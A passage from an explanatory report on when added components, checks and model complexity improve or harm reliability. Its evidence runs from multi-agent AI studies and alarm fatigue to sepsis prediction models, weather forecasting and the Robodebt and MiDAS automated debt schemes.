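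The vote itself can also go wrong. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official European web pages about chemicals and list the hazard warnings for each. On pages with several warnings, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69, and the weakest, a small model of the kind an office might run on its own computers, made 30 in 70. A majority vote was wrong once. If v is the chance that the vote-counting step fails and Φ the chance that at least two models fail, the system fails with probability

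v + (1 − v)Φ

If v were 5%, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The test covered only nine substances, so the exact rates mean little, but the reasoning applies generally. Voting protects an office that doesn't know which model is best, but one that has tested the models on its own cases can use the best one and maintain one fewer component.

### Teams of agents against one agent

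Most systems with several AI agents divide a job between them instead of voting on it. The largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. It tested one agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. The current version covers 260 combinations, using nine models from three companies. Every combination had the same instructions and tools, and the researchers matched computing budgets by giving the lone agent more rounds of reasoning, so the differences in results should come from how the agents were organised.

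| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers joined without checking | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents who debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator who checks their work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

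On average, the teams gained almost nothing, but results differed greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, where one agent could search company filings while another read the news, a team under a coordinator completed 63.1% of tasks and a lone agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In a planning test set in the game Minecraft, independent agents completed 17.0% and a lone agent 56.8%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Making an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order. A lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

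Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In software repair, for example, a single agent solved 52.2% of problems, and every kind of team did worse, by 2% to 15%. Few public bodies would deploy a system that failed more than half the time, so most of their systems would already be above that threshold before they considered adding agents.

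The threshold is a rough estimate. The formula behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance on combinations left out when the researchers fitted it (cross-validated R² = 0.373), although it picked the best arrangement for 87% of those combinations. The term that produces the threshold was statistically significant when they treated all 260 results as independent (p = 0.004), but not when they allowed for similarities among results on the same set of tasks (p = 0.105). They still call the effect their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor. However, this may show only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. Better support comes from the software-repair and command-line tests, where the threshold correctly predicted 94% of 16 pairings of a model and a test.

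The error amplification figures are estimates of how much extra work the agents' coordination mistakes caused, based on the text the agents produced as they worked. The figure of 17 for independent agents, which had no coordinator to check them, does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% failure rate of a lone agent. Teams with a coordinator failed on 53.7%. The coordinator therefore prevented the extra failures seen with independent agents, but on average its team was no better than a lone agent and took almost four times as many turns.

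Lone agents left out a fact established earlier in 16–25% of cases, and adding a coordinator cut this to 8.3%. Coordination mistakes, such as misread messages, occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator, but in 12.4% when agents could also message one another directly.

### What coordination costs, and whether newer models pay less

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five agents on twenty small programming jobs. Teams had a median of 4 failed tests when the researchers assigned the jobs in advance. The median rose to 19 when agents chose their own jobs, because they edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work, or started a job before the one it depended on was done. Teams that chose their own jobs worked at a median of 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned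 jobs. Assigning jobs in advance had a smaller drawback, which was that agents waited longer for the slowest one to finish.

Dividing work among agents can't speed up the parts that must happen in order. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work can run in parallel on s agents, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). When half the work must happen in order, no number of agents can more than double the speed. On the most sequential jobs, teams with assigned work were 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.8 times as much text.

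*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split the facts of 32 simple puzzles between two agents and compared the pair with one agent that saw everything. For the weakest of the 11 models, the success rate fell by about half when they worked in pairs. Failed pairs invented facts, did not ask each other for missing ones, did not combine what they knew, or accepted the partner's answer without working it out again. Instructions aimed at these four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss, so careful prompting can make a team more reliable with little extra effort.

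*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger groups of agents using three open models. With one model, teams of two were 15–49% less successful than a single agent, and teams of 50 were 80–100% less successful on the harder tasks. The agents usually shared enough information but failed to combine it. On the simplest tasks, 88% of the best model's agents came close to the right answer and 62% gave it exactly.

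Both experiments gave the single agent all the information, which favours it. A council that splits a file between agents only for convenience could also give one agent the whole file, and should expect better results if it did. Where the law keeps housing and medical records apart, no single agent could see everything, so the fair comparison is between several agents and officials who write to each other, which neither study tested.

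*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models how shared errors and garbled messages combine. In the model, a group of agents all succeed or fail together with probability ρ, and otherwise vote independently. Take three agents who are each right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If they are independent and the vote-counter reads every answer correctly, the majority is right 57.5% of the time. If ρ is 0.6, that falls to 56.0%. If the counter also misreads one answer in ten, it falls to 54.8%, slightly worse than asking one agent. With several layers of such votes, the loss repeats at each layer until the final answer is no better than a coin toss.

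Newer models change the size of the effect more than its direction. Kim, Gu and colleagues repeated their web-research test on GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models. The Gemini models completed 36% and 34% of tasks alone, and 50% and 48% in their best teams. GPT-5.2 completed 45% alone and 48% in its best team. This fits the idea that teams help most where a single agent is weak. But the most elaborate arrangement was not the best for any of the three models, although the researchers' formula had predicted it would be best for all of them. Independent agents, the worst arrangement in the main study, did better than one agent for both Gemini models.

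Sun and colleagues found that the loss from working in pairs shrank steadily as models improved, but even the strongest they tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still lost something. The more capable models released since then probably lose less by coordinating, but stronger models also do better alone, so a team has less to add.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

People often add a component because they fear that another will fail, but Perrow warned that safeguards can create new kinds of accident. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes three ways that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. First, an extra guard may help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of 20 has a 2% chance of including such a person, and a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance. Second, guards may relax because they assume that someone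 else is watching. Third, managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Each of these problems could happen in a benefits office. Every employee who can override a decision is another person a fraudster could bribe. A clerk who knows that software has screened a claim and that a supervisor will see it later may check it less closely. An office that trusts its reviewers may let the software decide harder cases. The agents in the puzzle experiment failed in a similar way to Sagan's guards when they accepted a partner's answer without working it out again. Sagan's argument rests on reasoning and historical cases, so it shows how backups can backfire but not how often they do.

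Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a safety feature can directly cause an accident. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up at steep angles, which could bring it closer to a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing also left the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS repeatedly force down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

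Neither aircraft was about to stall, so without MCAS the false reading would have been an instrument fault for the crew to deal with. Like the piece of zirconium that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor, MCAS was a safety feature that could itself do serious damage, and nothing checked the reading it acted on. Boeing's redesign added a comparison of the two sensors, keeps MCAS off when they disagree, and limits how often it can act.

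### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

An alarm that controls nothing can still do harm by using up staff attention. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alerts for 461 patients, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 88.8% were false.

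Staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or turn the sound down, which is known as alarm fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that the more unnecessary alarms a nurse had recently heard, the longer they took to respond to the next one. Some of that delay may be good judgement about which alarms matter, which the study could not separate from fatigue. Slow responses can still be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

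An extra alarm can therefore reduce the number of patients whom staff help, even if it detects patients the existing alarm misses. In the example used earlier, 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and a score catches 30 of them with 70 false alarms. If nurses respond to 90% of alarms, they reach 27 of these patients. Suppose the hospital adds a second score that catches 10 more patients but brings 200 more false alarms. If the nurses, now dealing with 310 alarms instead of 100, respond to only 60% of them, they reach 24 patients. The second score helps only if the response rate stays above 67.5%. A test of the score's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because it would not measure how nurses respond to the alarms.

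### When a check is worth its place

The same kind of arithmetic shows when a check pays for itself. Let e be the share of results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that the check corrects, and s the share of right results that it spoils, for example by rejecting a valid claim. The check makes the system more reliable if

c × e > s × (1 − e)

The ten-step grants process gets 9.6% of cases wrong. A final check that corrects 80% of these and spoils 1% of the good cases would cut the error rate to 2.8%. An eleventh step that was also 99% reliable but did more work instead of checking would raise it to 10.5%. But if the process were already 99% right, the same check would increase errors from 1.0% to about 1.2%, because it would have so few mistakes to correct. This may partly explain why teams of agents help least on tasks that one agent already does well.

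The evidence on agents fits this distinction between checking work and adding to it. A coordinator that checked every result before passing it on prevented the losses that unchecked agents caused, and coordinated teams gained most on tasks that divided naturally. Albayaydh and colleagues describe an even larger effect in a test of travel planning, where plans must meet many conditions at once. Strong reasoning models produced acceptable plans about 10% of the time alone and about 65% of the time with outside programs that checked the plans. A program that adds up the cost of a trip, for example, is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

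A second language model makes a weaker checker. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. Such a check has a high β, and the office also has to pay for and maintain it.

The clerk in the grants office is well placed to catch mistakes because she has to approve every payment before any money moves. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that a human reviewer is also a component with its own failure rate, and hers will depend on what the office shows her and how many cases she has to approve. If she reads the applicant's letter and bank statement, she can catch the agent's mistakes. If she sees only the agent's summary, a mistake in it will mislead her too, and with hundreds of cases to approve each day she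 may stop reading the summaries.

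## Which systems hold up better when conditions change?

Calculations about checks assume a fixed error rate, but a rate that an office measures this year may be wrong next year or in the next town. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use. This shift affects points-based scores as well as neural networks.

### Three kinds of change

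A score's PPV can fall when the patient population changes, even if the score works as well as before on each kind of patient. The ward score in the earlier example catches 30 of the 50 patients in 1,000 who deteriorate and raises 70 false alarms among the other 950. Suppose a hospital with healthier patients adopts it, and only 20 in 1,000 deteriorate there. If the score still catches 60% of the patients who deteriorate and raises false alarms at the same rate among the rest, it catches 12 of the 20 and raises about 72 false alarms. Its PPV falls from 30% to 14%.

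The mix of patients can also make a model look better than it is. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits. But 68% of those were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and such patients are mostly easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

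The definition of what is being measured can change while the patients stay the same. When Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's hospital-quality definition, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The tax department's redefined pay field was also a measurement change, but it affected an input rather than the outcome being predicted.

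The relation between inputs and outcome can change too. If doctors begin to give antibiotics at the first sign of fever, fewer fevers will turn into sepsis, and a model trained on older records will overestimate the risk. This kind of change is the hardest to correct because the hospital needs new cases with known outcomes to estimate new weights. After a change in the mix of patients, moving the alarm threshold may be enough.

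### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

A mild shift can expose a choice that nobody made deliberately. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on the test data. Suppose nurses at one hospital attach a monitor to every patient who is breathing fast, and to nobody else. Let f be 1 for a patient who is breathing fast, and m be 1 for a patient on a monitor. Three formulas then give every patient at that hospital the same score:

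s = −3 + 2f,  s = −3 + 2m,  s = −3 + f + m

No test on the hospital's own records can distinguish the three formulas. At a second hospital, which has no ward monitors, the first formula gives a patient who is breathing fast a risk of 27%, the second gives 5% and the third gives 12%.

D'Amour and colleagues at Google looked for this problem in systems that recognise images, read medical scans, process language and make predictions from health records. They trained the same kind of model on the same data several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers it started from. In all four areas, the resulting models performed equally well on the ordinary test but differed on stress tests, which check a model on particular groups of people, altered inputs or data from another source.

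Underspecification differs from a flaw in the data, such as the one in a skin cancer image model that D'Amour and colleagues cite. The model relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks did predict cancer in those photographs, the most accurate model would always use them, and retraining on the same photographs would not have helped.

The tied models form a Rashomon set. Rudin sees a large set as good news, because it probably contains a simple model. But training picks one member arbitrarily. A flexible model with thousands of inputs has many more pairs like f and m, and more ways to combine them, so more can go wrong outside the test. Simple models can fail this way too, since all three formulas above are regressions. But a nurse who reads the second formula can object that a monitor does not make anyone ill, and nobody can check a large neural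 network that way. D'Amour and colleagues say that ruling out implausible patterns need not make a model less accurate on the ordinary test.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

The tool at Mass General Brigham was the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected the independent tests. In the best known, published in 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan ran the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The review's pooled AUROC, across 11 sites and 922,754 patients,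 was 0.65. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was measured. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, though he says its analysis was not wrong. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that using antibiotics as an input also contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score partly reflected decisions doctors had already made, and hospitals differ in how early their doctors act.

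The first version was a logistic regression, so its failure is not evidence against complex models. Version 2, released in 2022, is a boosted-tree model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned version 2. Version 2 had the higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13–26% of version 2's alerts were correct, compared with 7–14% of the first version's.

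| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC, version 2 | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The more flexible model therefore held up better across hospitals than the simple one, but flexibility may not be the reason. Epic had also corrected faults in the first version, and the study did not test an untuned version 2 or a retuned regression.

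Settings did not carry over between hospitals even after tuning. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught well under 60% if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. Version 2's scores in the first hour are also unreliable without a prompt blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition within that hour and had no blood count, and the researchers had to leave them out of the accuracy figures.

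### Flu searches and last week's figure

Google Flu Trends used people's internet searches to predict the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a figure published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In February 2013, Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's figure, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* by Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014). Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014) report that Google's estimates also put that season's peak three weeks late.

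*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2021) found that Google's system was less accurate than a rule that uses no search data and assumes this week's share of visits will equal last week's.

Suppose, for example, that the shares in five successive weeks are 2.0%, 2.6%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.5%. In weeks two to five, the rule is wrong by 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points, and its error can never exceed one week's change. Suppose also that news reports lead healthy people to look up flu symptoms, and searches per real case double. A system with a fixed link between searches and flu will then estimate twice the true share every week until someone refits it.

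Google's pipeline drew on huge numbers of searches, but the model inside it was simple, a regression with a single explanatory variable (Santillana, 2014). The system's weakness was its input, because Google could not control why people searched. The rule used the CDC's own count, which cannot drift away from the figure the rule is meant to predict.

The rule always misses the week when flu starts to rise, which is when a warning is most useful. A better method might also have produced more accurate predictions from the search data. Lazer and colleagues judged the large errors largely avoidable, and Santillana proposed a replacement that outperformed Google's method. The episode supports regular refitting as much as it supports simple rules.

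### Weather without precedent

Record-breaking weather tests whether a model works outside the range of its data. For decades, weather services have made forecasts by solving the equations of atmospheric motion on large computers. Since 2022, developers have also trained neural networks on past weather, and these now beat the physics models on most average measures. A physics model is too large a program to count as a simple baseline, but people wrote its equations, and those equations don't change when the weather breaks a record.

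*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI models with the European weather centre's physics model. It looks at cases in 2018 and 2020 when heat, cold or wind at a place on land went beyond the 1979–2017 record for that place and month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but the physics model was more accurate on the records at nearly every forecast length. The AI forecasts of these records were too mild, and their errors were larger the further the weather went past the old record.

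The way developers trained those models explains part of this result. Each gives a single forecast and was trained to minimise either squared or absolute error. Squared error is smallest on average when the model forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, and absolute error is smallest when it forecasts the median. Suppose a town with a record of 41 °C has an 80% chance of 38 °C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 43 °C. The mean is 39 °C and the median is 38 °C, so even a perfect model of either kind would forecast a temperature below the record. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the forecast is four or five degrees too low and looks like a failure to cope with extremes. An ensemble, which is a set of forecasts representing the range of outcomes, would show 43 °C in a fifth of its members, which is more useful to anyone planning for a heatwave.

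AI ensembles do much better than a physics ensemble on record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles with the European centre's physics ensemble for 2022. They found that 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For the AI ensembles, the figure was 9% to 21%.

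A far simpler method did as well on that measure. Wessel and colleagues fitted a small regression at each location to correct the physics ensemble's average and spread, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the share of missed records fell to 9–16%. But the corrected ensemble gave records a probability about 1.4 times their actual frequency. On a score that also penalises false alarms, it improved on the raw physics ensemble by 14% three days ahead, compared with 21% and 24% for the two AI ensembles.

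The choice of reference data can change the ranking. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, and only 317,268 appear in both. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a coarser grid, and the ranking for heat and cold reversed when they switched datasets. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations and again found the AI ensembles ahead, although even these missed about half of the stations' records.

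AI models have a less secure lead on wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics model had smaller errors on observed wind records than AI models that give a single forecast, whichever dataset they used. Three of the four AI ensembles they tested beat the physics ensemble on wind records, while the fourth, a cut-down version of a larger model, did worse. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI ensemble predicted the position of tropical cyclones better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds, which the physics ensemble predicted more accurately.

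A city planning for heatwaves therefore has good reason to use an AI ensemble, though the tests on heat records cover only one year. An agency that has to judge whether buildings will survive a storm still needs the physics model's wind speeds. It can also combine AI and physics models, though this makes the pipeline longer. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found some of the largest and most consistent gains in these hybrids. In one case, researchers fed an AI model's forecast into a regional physics model, which extended useful forecasts of extreme rain in the 2023 floods in northern China from 3 days to 8.5.

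### What matters more than size

The range of situations in the training data seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Messori and colleagues describe two AI models that predicted the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. The models had learned from similar storms elsewhere in the world. When researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data, it struggled to predict the most severe ones.

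Hospital models fit the same pattern. eCARTv5, which was trained on a very large dataset, still outperformed simpler scores in other states, while the random forests for heart-attack patients did worse on new data. A large model trained on broad data can therefore be more robust than a simpler one, but a flexible model trained on a small local dataset often is not.

Any model holds up better when its inputs keep the same meaning. Breathing rate means the same thing in every hospital, but antibiotic orders depend on local prescribing habits, and web searches depend on the news. For each input, a buyer can check who could change its meaning and whether anyone would notice.

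Fixed scores also go wrong in new populations. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a score for adults who see a family doctor. Researchers tested a simplified version on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, where 37% had sepsis. It ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but 1.4 times as many had sepsis as it predicted. The ratio was 1.5 for the fuller formula.

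Recalibration can correct an error like this. A statistician takes recent patients with known outcomes and fits two numbers, a and b, in

s′ = a + b × s

where s is the model's original score before its conversion to a probability. The number a raises or lowers everyone's risk, and b stretches or shrinks the differences between patients. At the Dutch hospital the average prediction was about 26% and the true rate 37%, so with b left at 1, a would be roughly 0.5. A patient whose predicted risk was 20% would then have a risk of 29%. The same correction works on the output of a boosted-tree model or a neural network, so a hospital can recalibrate a product whose workings it cannot see. As long as b is positive, recalibration leaves the order of the patients unchanged. It therefore cannot repair a model that ranks them badly, which needs retraining or replacement.

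A hospital also needs to test a tool locally, which takes fewer cases than buyers may expect. If a tool really catches 60% of sepsis cases, a test on 100 cases will usually give a result between 50% and 70%. One hundred cases are enough to identify a tool that catches only a third, as Epic's first version did at Michigan, but too few to choose between tools that catch 60% and 65%. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 cases in just over a year, so it would have 100 in about three weeks.

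The test is most reliable when staff cannot see the scores, because alerts change what doctors order and so affect which patients later count as having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on local visits from early 2023, then ran it without showing staff the scores. They tracked its accuracy weekly from March to August 2024 and detected no decline. That is reassuring for the first year or so after training, but a hospital would have to keep checking, because a new blood test or a change in how doctors treat infections could alter how the model's inputs relate to sepsis at any time.

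## When is the simpler system the more dangerous one?

A simpler system can be the more dangerous one, although it usually looks like the safe choice when a hospital compares it with a new tool. Written rules have harmed people on a large scale, and long lists of them become as hard to maintain as learned models. For some jobs, a simple method misses cancers or causes car crashes that a complex one would not.

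### A year's pay divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, looked for benefit claimants who had declared less than they earned. Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which claimants declare as they go. The tax office instead held the total that each employer had paid the person over a period, often the whole year. The scheme's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the declarations. If the average was higher, the claimant had to explain the difference, or the department recorded a debt.

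Suppose Dan works from July to December for A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses his job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight from January to June. He correctly declares no earnings while on the benefit. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Dan's employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
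|---|---|---|
| Dan's real pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged pay | – | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | – | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt is A$5,850, and the scheme's usual 10% penalty brings it to A$6,435. Dan owes nothing.

The calculation is right for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few claimants do. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the public inquiry into the scheme, wrote in The Conversation that under 3% of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The share was between about 5% and 10% on the other payments he studied.

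Deanna Amato's case was real and much like Dan's. She had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and then claimed a student benefit. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the benefits agency, Centrelink, sent eight letters to an old address, recorded a debt of A$2,754 when she did not reply, and took her tax refund. After she went to court, Centrelink asked her former employer and bank for her actual earnings, which showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

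According to the Federal Court's compensation judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

### Did simplicity help anyone stop it?

The simplicity of Robodebt's income averaging helped people notice that it was wrong. Lawyers in Australia's Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not fit the law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the Royal Commission's overview, describes how outsiders also found the fault quickly. In September 2016 the scheme grew from about 1,000 recipients to 20,000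 letters a week. By December newspapers were reporting plainly wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister about the errors that averaging caused. The formula behind the wrong heart-risk scores in British surgeries was also simple and public, but those errors went unnoticed for years because, unlike Robodebt's, they didn't reach people as bills.

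The scheme ran for almost three more years after the problem was noticed. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman reported that year that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.

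Most recipients also could not contest a debt. The notices did not explain the calculation, and staff had left the compliance team's phone number off them so that people would answer online. The department asked for evidence of pay from up to five years earlier, though its website had told claimants to keep payslips for six months. Members of the appeals tribunal rejected averaging in a number of cases, but the tribunal did not publish those rulings. The department corrected the debts in those cases and went on averaging everyone else's pay.

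The simple rule did make the error easier to undo once the government gave in. Every debt based on averaging alone was unlawful for the same reason, so officials could cancel them as a class. If a neural network had calculated the debts, they might have had to argue each case separately. Even so, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes a huge and costly programme to find and refund the debts.

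Robodebt's most telling change was to remove most of the human review. The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before, but staff had reviewed only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact figures. The expected savings came from cutting this work. That made the process simpler, but it also removed the checks that caught errors. The resulting system was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, with little to slow the process between a wrong figure and a seized tax refund.

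The first court settlement, in 2021, was worth A$112 million. Documents that the Royal Commission made public led to a second, which Beach approved in June 2026 and which provides up to A$475 million more in compensation. Eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, or claim for their individual losses. Services Australia expects the first individual payments in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

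### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for claims where the claimant's information did not match the employer's. When it found one, it issued a finding of fraud without any human involvement, according to a lawyer quoted by Michigan Public (2015). Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot show.

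The Northern Express reported a case in which the system treated an innocent mismatch as fraud. A woman with a part-time job was paid every two weeks, so she halved her pay and declared that amount for each week. Her employer reported what she had actually earned week by week. She needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

Reports on MiDAS often give its error rate as 93%. That figure comes from a first state review of some of the 53,633 flagged cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The full review, published about eight months later, covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

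| How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these make about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The claimant had usually received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. In other cases the agency had relied on an employer's quarterly wage total and later found that the person had not earned the money in the weeks they claimed, the same mistake as Robodebt but over a shorter period.

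Investigators seem to have helped, but the agency did not assign cases to them at random, so the cases they received may have been different. Their record was still very poor. A person who uses the same rules and data to review a file that a computer has already marked as fraud will often reach the same conclusion.

Contesting a finding was hard here too. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Even a timely appeal might not stop collection. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman protested in time against a bill for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund six months later and took another three months to declare its finding void.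 The court ruled that people in his position could sue the state for damages. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) describes the resulting $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost their homes.

MiDAS is a less clear-cut example than Robodebt because its simple test was part of a large new computer system. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a fault in moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting the computer decide alone. Although anyone could state the rule in a sentence, claimants, and perhaps even staff, could not tell from it which record was wrong.

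### What happens to rules as they multiply

Robodebt and MiDAS ran on a few rules, and a common remedy for a crude rule is to add exceptions. The best-documented example of the result is XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980. Customers ordered Digital's computers in parts, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together. It was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. One rule might add a power supply if the parts in a cabinet needed more current than the existing supply could deliver.

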